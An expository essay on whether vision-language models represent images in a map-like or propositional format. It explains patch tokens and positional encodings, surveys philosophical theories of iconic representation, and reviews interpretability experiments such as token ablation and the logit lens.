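# Are the image features of vision-language models map-like or discrete, and how can one tell?

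## How does a picture become features inside a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most consist of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a few hundred vectors (long lists of numbers), and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the user's question.

Suppose a vision-language model is given a picture of a red square to the left of a blue circle on a white background and asked which shape is on the left. This is easy for current models. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on pictures of three simple items in a line, asking what lay on one side of the middle item. The newest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 100 per cent. So some state inside the model carries the information that the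 red square is on the left, and the question is how the model builds that state.

The state might work like a small map, with one part standing for the left side of the scene, another for the right side, and the relation between the parts mirroring the relation between the shapes. Philosophers call such a representation iconic. Or it might work like the phrase "red square, left of, blue circle", with a separate element for each object, property and relation, which would make it propositional. It might also combine features of both, as a seating plan with names on it does. Any of these would support the right answer, so researchers have to look at the vectors to tell which one the model uses.

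Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because Alibaba has published its design and researchers have experimented on its internals. Alibaba released the weights of a newer model that also accepts images, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Experiments on internals tend to lag releases by a generation or more.

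### From pixels to patch tokens

Suppose the picture is 384 pixels wide and 384 high, and each shape is 64 pixels across, the proportions that Cui and colleagues used for Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's image encoder, a vision transformer called SigLIP 2, cuts the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is 768 numbers. A single matrix, the same for every patch, converts these into a vector of 1,152 numbers. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) gives this width for a SigLIP 2 encoder of this size.

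If the red square lines up with the grid, it fills 16 patches with exactly the same pixels, so their vectors are identical. The 544 white patches are also identical to one another. The circle has four plain blue patches in the middle and twelve around them that each contain a piece of the edge. At this point a white patch in the top left corner has the same vector as one at the bottom right, and a transformer has no built-in information about which patches are neighbours. The network therefore needs a positional encoding, which supplies each patch's place in the grid.

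Designers do this in two main ways. In an absolute encoding, each place in the grid has its own learned vector, and the network adds it to the patch vector:

z = Ex + p

where x is the patch's pixels, E the shared matrix and p the vector for that place. Nulli, in *De-mystifying Multimodal Learning*, likens these vectors to GPS coordinates. Some models build p by adding one vector for the row and another for the column, so that all patches in a column share a component.

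Rotary encoding (RoPE) adds nothing to the patch vectors. It acts inside the attention layers, where the network compares a "query" vector from one patch with a "key" vector from another to decide how much information should pass between them. RoPE takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the comparison becomes

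(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

where R is a rotation and θ a fixed angle. Only the difference n − m remains on the right-hand side, so the comparison depends on how far apart the patches are and in which direction. For images, some pairs of numbers rotate with the row and others with the column.

Google's Gemma 3 uses learned absolute positions, while Qwen2-VL's encoder uses only rotation. Qwen3-VL uses both, and it interpolates the absolute vectors to fit pictures of different sizes (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Gemma 4 also uses both in its image encoders (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

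The vectors then pass through 27 layers. In each layer, the attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from other patches to each patch's vector, and a small network transforms the result. A vector that at first encoded only the color red can come to encode that its patch is near an edge, or that there is something blue further to the right. The vectors are usually called patch tokens because each one starts from a single patch, but by the last layer a vector may no longer describe only that patch.

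How quickly information can spread across an image depends on the encoder's design. In Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, 28 of the 32 encoder layers let a patch exchange information only within a window of 112 × 112 pixels (8 × 8 patches). The other four let patches exchange information across the whole image, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

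### From the encoder to the language model

Next, a small network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors to the width that the language model takes, and often reduces their number as well. Qwen3-VL's projector joins each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patch vectors and feeds them through two layers to produce one token. This reduces our picture from 576 vectors to 144 tokens in a 12 × 12 grid. Four of those tokens come from the red square's location, four from the circle's, and the other 136 from the white background.

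Gemma 3 compresses more strongly. It resizes every picture to 896 × 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches and averages their vectors down to 256 before a linear projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). This bears on whether the features are map-like, because averaging can lose spatial arrangement. When a projector joins four vectors end to end, their order still shows which was top left and which bottom right, and later layers can use it. An average doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, so the arrangement inside each averaged block survives only if the vectors themselves encode some of it.

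The number of tokens is thus a design choice. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of 448 × 448 pixels, which become 256 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. Gemma 4 lets the user choose one of five upper limits, from 70 to 1,120 tokens. In the Qwen series since Qwen2-VL, the number of tokens increases with the size of the picture.

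The language model receives the 144 image tokens in its input sequence, next to the tokens of the question. The sequence has only one dimension, so in a grid 12 tokens wide, the token directly below another comes 12 places later. Qwen3-VL therefore encodes position a second time inside the language model, using a rotary encoding with separate components for height, width and, in videos, time. It also takes vectors from three intermediate depths of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that these extra vectors have the same grid and number of tokens as the main set. The "image features" of Qwen3-VL are therefore four sets of vectors, and an experimenter who changes only one set leaves the other three in place.

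The vectors come in a grid because the picture is cut up that way, and a network with random weights would have the same grid. The grid alone does not show that the representation is a map. The tokens would count as a map of the scene only if their contents matched their places and later layers used the arrangement.

A few models have no image encoder. The 12-billion-parameter "unified" version of Gemma 4 passes patches of 48 × 48 pixels through little more than a pair of linear layers and position vectors, and the language model does the rest of the visual processing. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that models with such simple front ends were still far worse at answering questions about images than models with a real encoder. Without an encoder, any representation of the scene, whatever its form, must develop inside the language model.

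### One vector or many

Many image encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, or from similar training. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and trains both on captioned pictures, so that the vector for a picture ends up close to the vector for its own caption and far from those for other captions. Comparing pictures with captions this way requires a single vector per picture, and combining many token vectors into one is called pooling. CLIP pools through an extra token that gathers information from the patches by attention. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that averages its token vectors instead.

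Vision-language models usually use the patch tokens rather than the pooled vector. The document-search model in *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), for example, uses SigLIP 2 without its pooling head. This difference matters a lot for the question of format, because a pooled vector has no parts lying side by side that could stand for the left and right of the scene. It may still encode that the square is on the left, but it would have to do so differently, for instance along a direction in vector space. Evidence about CLIP's pooled vector therefore does not settle what format the same encoder's patch tokens have.

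Pooling may also lose detail. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) compared a new encoder with 13 others on recognising small details in high-resolution pictures, and every encoder scored within 10 points of chance when processing the full image. Compressing a whole photograph into a single vector could explain these scores, but the benchmark does not isolate pooling as the cause.

Joining the encoder to a language model takes further training, and developers differ in how much of the encoder they change during it. Alibaba first trained only Qwen3-VL's projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on far more. Google kept Gemma 3's encoder fixed while training the language model, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). The form of that encoder's vectors therefore cannot be an adaptation to Gemma's language model.

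A linear map can be enough to connect an image encoder to a language model. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a working model in which the researchers trained only this map and kept CLIP's encoder and the language model fixed. A linear map like this acts on each token separately, so it would pass on a map-like arrangement or a list-like code equally well.

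### Vehicle and content

Researchers call the things they find in these vectors "features". The word can mean something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace the confusion to a distinction philosophers have long drawn between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state represents. In our example, the content is the redness of the square, and the vehicle might be a pattern across the numbers of four tokens.

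The word "feature" came to have two uses through early work on image classifiers. Single neurons seemed to respond to single visual properties, such as red or a vertical edge, so one word could name both the neuron and the property. Researchers now think that networks spread many properties over the same neurons, as directions in activation space, so using one word for both works less well. "Feature direction" is the safer term for the vehicle that represents the property.

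Vehicles need not share the properties of their contents. A vector that represents red is not red. The sentence "the circle has the square on its left" describes our picture correctly, even though the word "circle" is to the left of the word "square". So finding that a model represents a spatial relation does not show that it does so spatially. Whether image features are map-like or discrete depends on what parts the vehicles have and how those parts combine. Williams and colleagues note that general talk of features does not distinguish between representing single objects, properties and relations and representing whole facts.

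Philosophers use "representation" more strictly than most engineers, who may apply it to any pattern of activations. In the philosophical sense, a pattern's function must be to carry information about something outside the system and so guide what the system does. A pattern that correlates with red squares but that no later layer uses would not qualify.

### Three tools for looking inside

A linear probe tests whether one can read a property off a vector. The researcher collects activation vectors h from pictures with known labels and fits a matrix W and an offset b so that y = Wh + b predicts the label, leaving the model unchanged. Cui and colleagues trained such probes to tell whether a patch vector came from the left, middle or right square, and the results differed between the two kinds of positional encoding. At the encoder's input, the probe was right every time on Gemma 3 but no better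 than chance on Qwen2-VL, where it became perfect after about ten layers.

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where each d is a feature direction, each z is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The researcher then names an element by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

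An interchange intervention tests what a state does by running the model on two inputs, copying part of the activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. For example, one could make a second picture in which the square and the circle have swapped places, copy the tokens that supposedly carry the layout from its run into the run on the first picture, and see whether the answer to "which shape is on the left?" changes from square to circle.

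The form of the representation matters to anyone who uses these tools to inspect a model. Savietto and colleagues describe a typical error, in which a model reports a red circle when the picture contains a red square and a green circle. An inspector looking for the cause might run a sparse autoencoder over all the image tokens and pool the results into a list of active concepts: red, green, square, circle. The same list would fit a picture of a green square and a red circle. If the model encodes which colour goes with which shape in the arrangement of its tokens, the pairing may be present in the image encoder's output but missing from the list, and the inspector would blame the wrong part of the model.

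## What makes a representation picture-like, map-like or propositional?

A representation's format is its general kind of structure, meaning what sort of parts it has and how they combine. In *Perceptual Pluralism*, Quilty-Dunn gives the example of "brown cow" and "large yawning tiger", which have different structures but the same format because both are English phrases. A photograph of a tiger has a different format.

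Two representations can have the same content but different formats. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, points out that a very long sentence could give the colour of every pixel in a picture, which would be enough to rebuild the picture. For our picture of the red square and the blue circle, the sentence would have 147,456 clauses. To find out which shape is on the left, a reader would have to search for the clauses about red and blue and compare their coordinates. Camp therefore identifies format by how the marks function, meaning how users read and manipulate them and how altering one part affects the content of the whole. Ink, silicon and brain tissue can all support the same format.

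Some philosophers think that format and content are less independent than this suggests. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, argues that the structure of a mental map gives it a different kind of content from a belief, closer to a distribution of things in space than to a proposition. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, also holds that a representation's kind of content depends on its structure. Experimenters can mostly set this dispute aside, because they can fix the scene and the right answer and then investigate how the vectors encode them.

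### The picture principle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that pictures and sentences differ in how they can be divided. Clarke (2021), in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, quotes Fodor's 2007 rule, the picture principle: if P is an icon of X, then "parts of P are pictures of parts of X". If we print our picture and cut the red square down the middle, each piece of paper still shows part of the scene, as would pieces of any other shape. The sentence "The square is red" divides into "the square" and "is red", and then into words, but the string "quare is r" stands for nothing. In Fodor's terms, sentences have a canonical decomposition, a fixed division into meaningful parts, which he thought pictures lack.

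In *Is Iconic Memory Iconic?*, Quilty-Dunn says that the parts of an icon correspond to parts of what it represents. Each part also represents several properties at once, which he calls holism. For example, the part of our picture at the square's top left corner shows a colour, a place and two edges meeting at a right angle, whereas the word "red" in the phrase "red square" gives only the colour.

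Holism follows from the parts principle if the parts of the icon also match the parts of the scene one to one. If exactly one part of the icon corresponds to the corner of the square, and the icon represents both the colour and the shape there, then that part has to represent both. Without one-to-one matching, different parts can represent different properties of the same place. For example, a printer may separate a colour picture into several sheets, one for each ink. Every place in the picture then has a part on each sheet, and each of those parts represents a single property besides its location.

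An icon can be holistic without showing every property. A black-and-white photograph leaves out hue, but each part still shows both how bright a surface is and where it is. There is also a limit to how finely an icon divides into parts that represent something. The smallest may be single pixels, since a molecule of ink represents nothing. Quilty-Dunn offers the two marks as features of typical icons rather than a definition, and expects research on perception to complete the account.

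Clarke separates two readings of the parts principle. On the weak reading, parts of the representation stand for parts of the scene, and relations between the parts stand for relations in the scene. On the strong reading, the parts must also picture what they stand for, so their own parts stand for smaller parts of the scene, down to the smallest ones. A photograph satisfies both readings, while a seating plan satisfies only the weak one. The name "Mariam" in the second row stands for a student who sits there, but its letters do not stand for parts of her.

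Only the strong reading implies holism. A label that means "red here" doesn't specify the red thing's size or shape. Much of the disagreement about whether vision is "iconic" arises because writers have different readings in mind, and the same could easily happen with neural networks. A grid of patch tokens might satisfy the weak reading even if each token worked more like a name than a small picture.

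### Evidence from human vision

Clarke argues against the view that early human vision is picture-like in the strong sense. By early vision he means the pre-attentive stage, which processes large parts of the visual field in parallel before attention settles on particular things. His argument gives a precise idea of what could lie between a picture and a list of symbols, though it has no direct bearing on what a neural network does.

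The usual reason for thinking that this stage uses icons is its capacity. People find an item that differs from all the others in one feature, such as a red bar among green ones, about as quickly and accurately among thirty items as among three. A description of thirty bars needs more words than a description of three, so it should take longer to produce and read, but a photograph of thirty bars needs no more pixels than a photograph of three. Quilty-Dunn makes the same point with light stickers on a dark wall. An icon of the wall represents every visible part of its surface whether or not a sticker is there, so thirty stickers are no harder to represent than three, provided the amount of contrast stays the same.

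A vision-language model uses the same number of patch tokens no matter how many shapes a picture contains. This follows from the grid its designers chose, so it isn't evidence about whether the model's representations are picture-like, map-like or propositional.

Clarke then considers searches for an odd combination. Suppose the target is the only line that is both grey and horizontal, among grey vertical lines and black horizontal ones. People take longer and make more mistakes as the number of lines increases. This is a problem for the strong reading, because if an icon makes an odd item stand out by depicting its colour, and depicts colour and orientation together in the same parts, then an odd combination should stand out just as well.

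People also combine features wrongly, making errors that psychologists call illusory conjunctions. In a 1982 experiment, Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people three coloured letters, such as a blue T, a green X and a red O, while preventing them from attending directly to the letters. The participants regularly reported combinations that were not there, such as a blue O. They were significantly less likely to report a colour or letter absent from the display, which suggests that they had perceived the features correctly but combined them wrongly. The same errors occur with parts of shapes. In a later experiment, people saw dollar signs in displays that contained only S shapes and triangles, apparently because they had combined an S with the edge of a triangle.

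If the same part of a representation encoded both the blue and the T, the blue could hardly be assigned to the O. Clarke concludes that early vision encodes such features separately and so is not holistic.

One could respond by dropping the parts principle and calling a representation iconic if its properties mirror the properties it represents. A mercury thermometer fits this description, because the height of the mercury rises with the temperature. So does a paint sample, which represents a colour by having that colour. This "analogue" conception avoids holism, because a paint sample can represent a colour without representing a shape. But it again leaves the unlimited capacity of early vision unexplained. If early vision consisted of separate samples, one for each feature of each item, thirty items would need more samples than three. Clarke adds that mirroring alone also fails to explain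 why people seem to rotate mental images when they compare shapes.

### Analogue and digital maps

Clarke's solution is what he calls an analogue map. Its elements are arranged to mirror the layout of the scene, and each element varies by degrees with the property it represents. His example is a map of the United States in which each state is a deeper blue the more cases of Lyme disease it reports. He proposes that early vision contains several of these maps, including one for colour and one for the orientation of edges.

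A digital map has the same kind of layout but fills it with discrete labels. It might mark every red place with an X and leave the others blank. The X has an arbitrary relation to redness, so another letter would do as well. Clarke attributes a digital-map view like this to several philosophers who developed Treisman's idea of "feature maps".

Both kinds of map can account for illusory conjunctions. If colours are on one map and edges on another, each map can be right while a later process combines them wrongly. Both can also explain the capacity results, because an element for each place is available regardless of how many items there are. Illusory conjunctions are more common between items that are close together, as we would expect if features have noisy positions in a layout that mirrors the scene. A carelessly written description of where things are would not produce this pattern, because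 errors caused by bad handwriting would not cluster around the right location.

To choose between the two, Clarke turns to cases in which the odd item fails to stand out because it differs too little from the others. The mercury levels for 99° and 100° are nearly the same height and easy to confuse, whereas the numerals "99" and "100" look less alike than "99" and "90" do. So one would expect analogue elements to lead to confusion between similar values. Search is also asymmetric, since a bright item among dim ones may stand out when a dim item among bright ones does not. If brighter places produce stronger activity, a later process can find the bright item by looking for the strongest response, much as one can find the longest piece of spaghetti in a packet by tapping one end on a table.

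I find the evidence for separate features less secure than the distinction between the two maps.

In *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, Quilty-Dunn describes a 2008 experiment by Mordkoff and Halterman, who asked people to respond to a coloured shape in the middle of a screen and ignore the shapes beside it. Certain combinations of colour and shape at the sides, such as a yellow diamond, tended to appear when the correct response was a particular key, such as the left-hand one. These combinations affected how well people responded, even when neither the colour nor the shape alone predicted the right key. So people seem to have registered the combinations without attending to them. Quilty-Dunn also cites recordings from the primary visual cortex of primates, in which most cells that strongly preferred certain colours also strongly preferred certain orientations.

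These findings are compatible with illusory conjunctions if vision combines features in more than one way. Quilty-Dunn thinks it does. On this view, some early representations are holistic icons, but people report what they saw using later representations that keep colour and shape separate, and the illusory conjunctions in Treisman and Schmidt's experiments arose at this later stage. A vision-language model may also use different formats at different stages, so a result about one layer need not hold for the next.

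Quilty-Dunn also suggests how a single part can carry several properties without being a list of symbols. A pixel has a hue, a saturation, a brightness and two spatial coordinates, so it can be treated as a point in a five-dimensional space. These values are properties of the pixel, as brownness is a property of a chair, and not separate pieces of it, as the chair's legs are. A patch token is also a point in a many-dimensional space, but so is any vector, including one that encodes a sentence. Whether the token represents colour and shape as separable pieces depends on how the network uses those dimensions.

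### How maps differ from sentences

A digital map contains word-like labels, so one might think that it is just a set of sentences laid out on paper. Several philosophers have analysed maps in roughly this way. Camp discusses a proposal by Ian Pratt, in which a marker X at the point (x, y) is true if and only if

I(X) is located at μ(x, y)

where I assigns things in the world to markers and μ assigns places in the world to points on the map. In a seating plan, I takes the name "Mariam" to Mariam and μ takes the second row on paper to the second row in the room. The marker then looks like a predicate and the point like a subject.

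Camp accepts that such analyses are largely right about the conditions under which a map is true, but denies that they describe how maps work. In her account, propositional structure has four typical features. It combines a few discrete elements at a time, it can combine elements of very many kinds, it gives the elements unequal roles (as with subject and predicate), and it can apply to its own results. A sentence can attribute almost any property to almost anything, whereas placing a marker on a map always makes the same kind of claim, that X is here. The label can be as arbitrary as any word, but the spatial arrangement already has a meaning, which limits what a map can express. Camp drew the contrast between maps and language earlier, in *Thinking with maps* (2007).

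Heck describes related limits: no map is the negation of a map of Boston, and no map means "either this layout or that one". But maps are easier to update when something moves. Shifting one marker changes its relations to many others at once, whereas separate beliefs about those relations would each need to change. Heck cautions that a mental map might record only the relations between nearby things, in which case parts of it could fail to fit together, like the staircases in an Escher drawing.

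Maps and descriptions also differ in what an omission means. In an analysis by Casati and Varzi that Camp discusses, an area of the map without the colour for forest represents a place without forest. A description that doesn't mention forest leaves open whether there is any.

### Disputes over the word "iconic"

Tyler Burge uses "iconic" for the broad analogue conception. According to Clarke, Burge's examples include paint samples, bar graphs, abacuses and musical notation as well as maps and pictures. This usage is coherent but helps little with the question about image features, because a single feature direction along which activation grows with redness would be iconic in Burge's sense, even in a pooled vector with no separate parts for the left and right of the image.

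Ned Block, who holds that perception is iconic and thought is not, has written that nobody has adequately defined iconicity. Quilty-Dunn reports this and replies that a definition need not come first. One could defend his position by pointing out that biologists studied genes before they could say what genes were made of. Similarly, the two marks are worth using if representations that have them explain how people search displays or remember scenes. The reply is reasonable for psychology, which has a long record of such explanations. Research on the image features of neural networks has a much shorter record, so it is safer there to say which mark an experiment tests than to call the result iconic.

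Piotr Kozak rejects the picture principle in *Thinking in Images* (2023), denying that every slice of an image represents something and arguing that images do have a canonical decomposition. The Brains Blog's *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition*, a commentary on the book, supports him with the example of a portrait of Saint Augustine. A piece cut out at random may not let a viewer pick out or recognise anything. The commentary proposes that the meaningful parts of an image are those that match how people divide a scene into objects.

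Much here depends on what a part must do to represent something. A patch from the middle of our blue circle is plain blue. Nobody could recognise a circle in it, but it still shows that the surface at that place is blue. Fodor needs a part only to show what is at its place, while Kozak asks for something closer to recognisability. Quilty-Dunn avoids the problem by leaving open whether every slice has meaning. He claims that icons do not divide into separate parts for separate individuals and properties, which can hold even if Kozak's objection is right.

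Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, moves the distinction from the representations to the rules for interpreting them. Imagine a dial that tells someone how many gallons of water a tank contains, from 0 to 4. Under one rule, the content is

gallons = angle × 1/45

so 45° means one gallon and 90° means two. Under another rule, somebody has rolled a die to pair the angles with amounts: 90° means none, 180° means one gallon, 45° means two, and so on. Both rules use the same dial and the same five amounts. A person who knows what 0° and 45° mean under the first rule can work out 90°, but under the second one has to look it up.

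For Greenberg, the first rule is fully iconic because it computes the content from the angle in the same way for every angle. The second is fully symbolic because it is a list of arbitrary pairs. Many rules fall in between. A rule could use different formulas for two ranges of the dial, or let the range also indicate whether the tank is black or white. Stick figures on public signs also fall in between, since their general form means "person" by convention, while the angles of their limbs show the person's posture.

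Greenberg also applies the distinction between iconic and symbolic separately to the elements of a representation and to their arrangement. In a seating plan, the names are symbolic but their arrangement is iconic. Even a line drawing can have this mixture, if black means an edge and white means a surface. In a colour photograph, the elements are iconic as well. Mixed cases like the seating plan are the main reason to doubt that "map-like" and "discrete" are opposites.

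### When an arrangement counts

The word "cuckoo" sounds like the bird's call, but speakers do not use the resemblance to work out what the word means, and they would still call the bird a cuckoo if it only screeched. Greenberg therefore counts the word as a symbol. Likewise, spatial arrangement contributes to what a representation means only if whatever reads the representation uses that arrangement.

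Without this condition, maps would be too easy to find. Heck gives the example of numbers assigned arbitrarily to temperatures. One can always define a relation between the numbers that matches "colder than", but it will usually be artificial and explain nothing. A researcher with 144 vectors of thousands of numbers each can choose from an enormous number of relations between them, so finding one that mirrors the layout of the scene is weak evidence for a map unless later layers respond to that relation. The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a mirroring that passes this test an exploitable structural correspondence. It requires that processing be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles and that the matching relation in the world matter to the task.

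The arrangement can be functional rather than physical. A computer can store our picture as a single row of pixels, but if a program treats a pixel and the one directly below it as neighbours, they are neighbours in a functional space, where closeness depends on how processing relates the parts. Philosophers who believe in picture-like mental images usually have a functional space in mind, since they don't expect a physical square to appear in the brain when someone imagines one.

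In an image encoder, too, which patches count as close together depends on how attention uses their positional encodings. So although Cui and colleagues could read positions at the input of Gemma 3's encoder, this alone does not show that the model uses them as a layout.

### One scene in four formats

The distinctions are easier to see in our example. The picture is the 384 × 384 grid of coloured pixels. The analogue map consists of two sheets with the same layout. On one, each place has a gauge that varies with the hue there, and on the other, a gauge that varies with the tilt of any edge. The digital map is a sheet of paper with the label "red square" on the left and "blue circle" on the right. The list of propositions, with a and b as names for the two shapes, is

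Red(a), Square(a), Blue(b), Circle(b), LeftOf(a, b)

Here is what happens if someone changes a part of each.

| Format | Cut out a part | Move a part | Recolour a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Any piece still shows the colour and edges of some part of the scene | Moving the square's pixels changes its position relative to everything else | The new colour covers an area with a definite shape |
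| Analogue map | A piece of the colour sheet still gives the hue at each place, but no edges | Moving readings on both sheets moves the square; moving them on one separates its colour from its edges | The hue readings can change by any small amount, and the edge readings stay the same |
| Digital map | A whole label keeps its meaning, but half a word has none | Moving a label changes its position relative to every other label | Someone has to replace the word "red"; the colour of the ink is irrelevant |
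| List of propositions | Each sentence keeps its meaning, but half a predicate has none | Changing the order of the sentences has no effect; moving the square requires a new LeftOf sentence | Someone has to replace Red(a) with another sentence |

Cutting also shows what each format can leave out. Removing Red(a) from the list leaves a square of unspecified colour to the left of the circle. Removing LeftOf(a, b) leaves two coloured shapes with no specified arrangement. The picture cannot show the two shapes without giving them colours and an arrangement. The digital map must also show the arrangement, but it can omit the colour if the word "red" is crossed out. The effect of removing the whole label depends on how one reads blanks. Under Casati and Varzi's rule, the map then represents a scene with no red square on the left, whereas deleting every sentence about a from the list leaves open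 whether there is one.

Of the four formats, only the analogue map can produce an illusory conjunction directly from a small error. If the red and blue readings swap places on the colour sheet while the edges stay fixed, the map represents a blue square and a red circle. The equivalent error in the list is swapping the names in Red(a) and Blue(b). Misplaced labels could cause the same error in a digital map if it kept colours and shapes on separate sheets. A model that pairs colours and shapes wrongly could therefore have any of these formats, and learning more would require checking which pairs of objects it confuses and how far apart those objects are.

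Maps and lists of sentences seem to differ most clearly when an object moves. If the leftmost of ten objects in a row moves to the far right, its left-right relation to the other nine reverses. A map needs one change, but a list with a sentence for every pair needs nine new sentences. If someone forgets to replace one, the list may imply that the moved object is both to the left and to the right of another object, which is impossible for a single marker on a map.

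A list can avoid this by giving coordinates, such as At(a, 96, 192) and At(b, 288, 192), instead of the LeftOf sentence. A single change to the coordinates of a then alters its relation to everything else, as on a map. The list still has discrete, sentence-like parts whose order makes no difference, but a process that reads it can work out any spatial relation by comparing numbers. A positional encoding attached to a patch vector could serve as those coordinates. The format then depends partly on whether later layers use the positions as a layout in which nearness affects processing, or as two more facts to look up about each object.

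Recolouring the square tests the elements rather than the layout. In the picture and the analogue map, the square can turn from red to orange through any number of intermediate shades, and a small change in the representation makes a small change in what it represents. In the digital map and the list, a word gives the colour, and it either changes to another word or stays the same. This difference would remain even if all four had the same spatial layout.

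"Map-like or discrete?" is therefore two questions. The first is whether relations between the elements mirror relations in the scene, and whether later processing uses them. The second is whether each element varies by degrees with what it represents or belongs to a fixed stock of labels, and whether it represents one property or several. A seating plan is both map-like and discrete. A row of thermometers in no particular order is neither, since each reading varies by degrees but the arrangement of the thermometers means nothing.

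The 144 tokens of our picture could have any of these combinations. If a researcher found one direction for "red" and another for "square" in the tokens on the left, that would be evidence about the elements, but the tokens might still form a map. Evidence about the arrangement would come from swapping tokens between two places, if this changed the model's answer about which shape is on the left. The contents of the tokens could still be discrete, like the names on a plan.

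## Does each patch feature stand for the part of the scene it comes from?

One quick argument for treating the features of a vision-language model as a map needs no experiment. Each vector comes from one patch, and the vectors form the same grid as the patches. So each part of the representation must stand for a part of the scene, and neighbouring parts for neighbouring places. If this is right, the features satisfy the weak reading of the parts principle.

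The argument assumes that a vector still describes its own patch after the encoder's last layer, and that the network treats vectors next to each other in the grid as neighbours, but the design guarantees neither.

### Attention without positions

Attention is the only step in which patches exchange information, and its formula contains no grid. If the rows of a matrix X are the patch vectors, attention without positional encoding computes

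A(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, with Q = XW₁, K = XW₂ and V = XW₃

where the W's are learned matrices and d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ compares every patch with every other, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. Call this matrix of weights S.

Now shuffle the patches with a permutation matrix P, so that the input is PX. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV. The comparison scores are the same numbers with their rows and columns in a new order, so the weights become PSPᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix,

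A(PX) = PSPᵀPV = PSV = P A(X)

The remaining steps in each layer act on every vector separately, so the same holds for a whole encoder f built from such layers:

f(PX) = P f(X)

Without positional encoding, shuffling the patches would only reorder the output vectors. Suppose the red square and the blue circle in our picture swap places, and both line up with the grid. The new picture contains the same 576 patches in a different order, so the encoder would produce the same 576 vectors in a different order, and their average would be identical for the two scenes. Any information about the layout inside the vectors therefore depends on the positional encoding and on how the network has learned to use it.

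With an absolute position encoding, each patch vector includes information about the patch's position, so the tokens can still encode how the patches are arranged even if the token order is lost.

Attention also undermines the assumption that a token describes only its own patch. In an encoder with global attention, a token can receive information from anywhere in the picture after a single layer, and the CLIP encoders in many vision-language models have 24 layers. Researchers have to measure how much of a token's content remains local.

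### Removing an object's tokens

The most direct measurement comes from Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They studied LLaVA 1.5, an open model that joins a CLIP encoder to a language model and keeps one token for each of 576 patches. From simple photographs with a single small object of some kind, such as one dog, they kept the 4,318 in which the model named the object correctly but failed to when noise covered it.

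They then gave the encoder the intact photograph but replaced some of its output tokens with an average token before passing them to the language model. They asked the model to describe the image and to say whether the object was there. For another 100 images, they asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
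|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the object's location | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| The same plus a ring one token wide | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| The same plus a ring two tokens wide | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Those with the most influence on the answer, by a gradient method | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 |

Replacing about 33 tokens in and around the object did far more damage than replacing 250 at random, so information about the object is concentrated near its place in the grid. The same pattern appeared in a second model, LLaVA-Phi.

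In the first row, the model still named the object in two thirds of its descriptions, even with every token at the object's location gone. It had failed on these same images when noise hid the object, so it was probably not guessing from context. The encoder must have passed information about the object to other tokens, and the jump in the second row suggests that much of it went to the immediate neighbours. But noise might mislead the model in a way that an average token does not, in which case some of the correct answers could be guesses.

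The experiment shows where information about an object's identity is located. It does not show that the token from a dog's ear stands for the ear and the token from its paw for the paw, since every token in the dog's region might carry the same content, "dog".

### Reading tokens as words

Neo and colleagues examined single tokens with the logit lens, a technique others had developed for text. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final-layer vector by a matrix to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers and takes the word or fragment with the highest score. Neo and colleagues applied it to the vectors at the image token positions.

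The image tokens match no meaningful words when they enter the language model, but in the middle and late layers many match words for what appears at their position in the image. Some of these words are quite specific. Tokens on a patterned sweater matched "cross" and "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and tokens on a child's face matched "look" and "gaz". So tokens from one object can differ in ways that fit their own patches.

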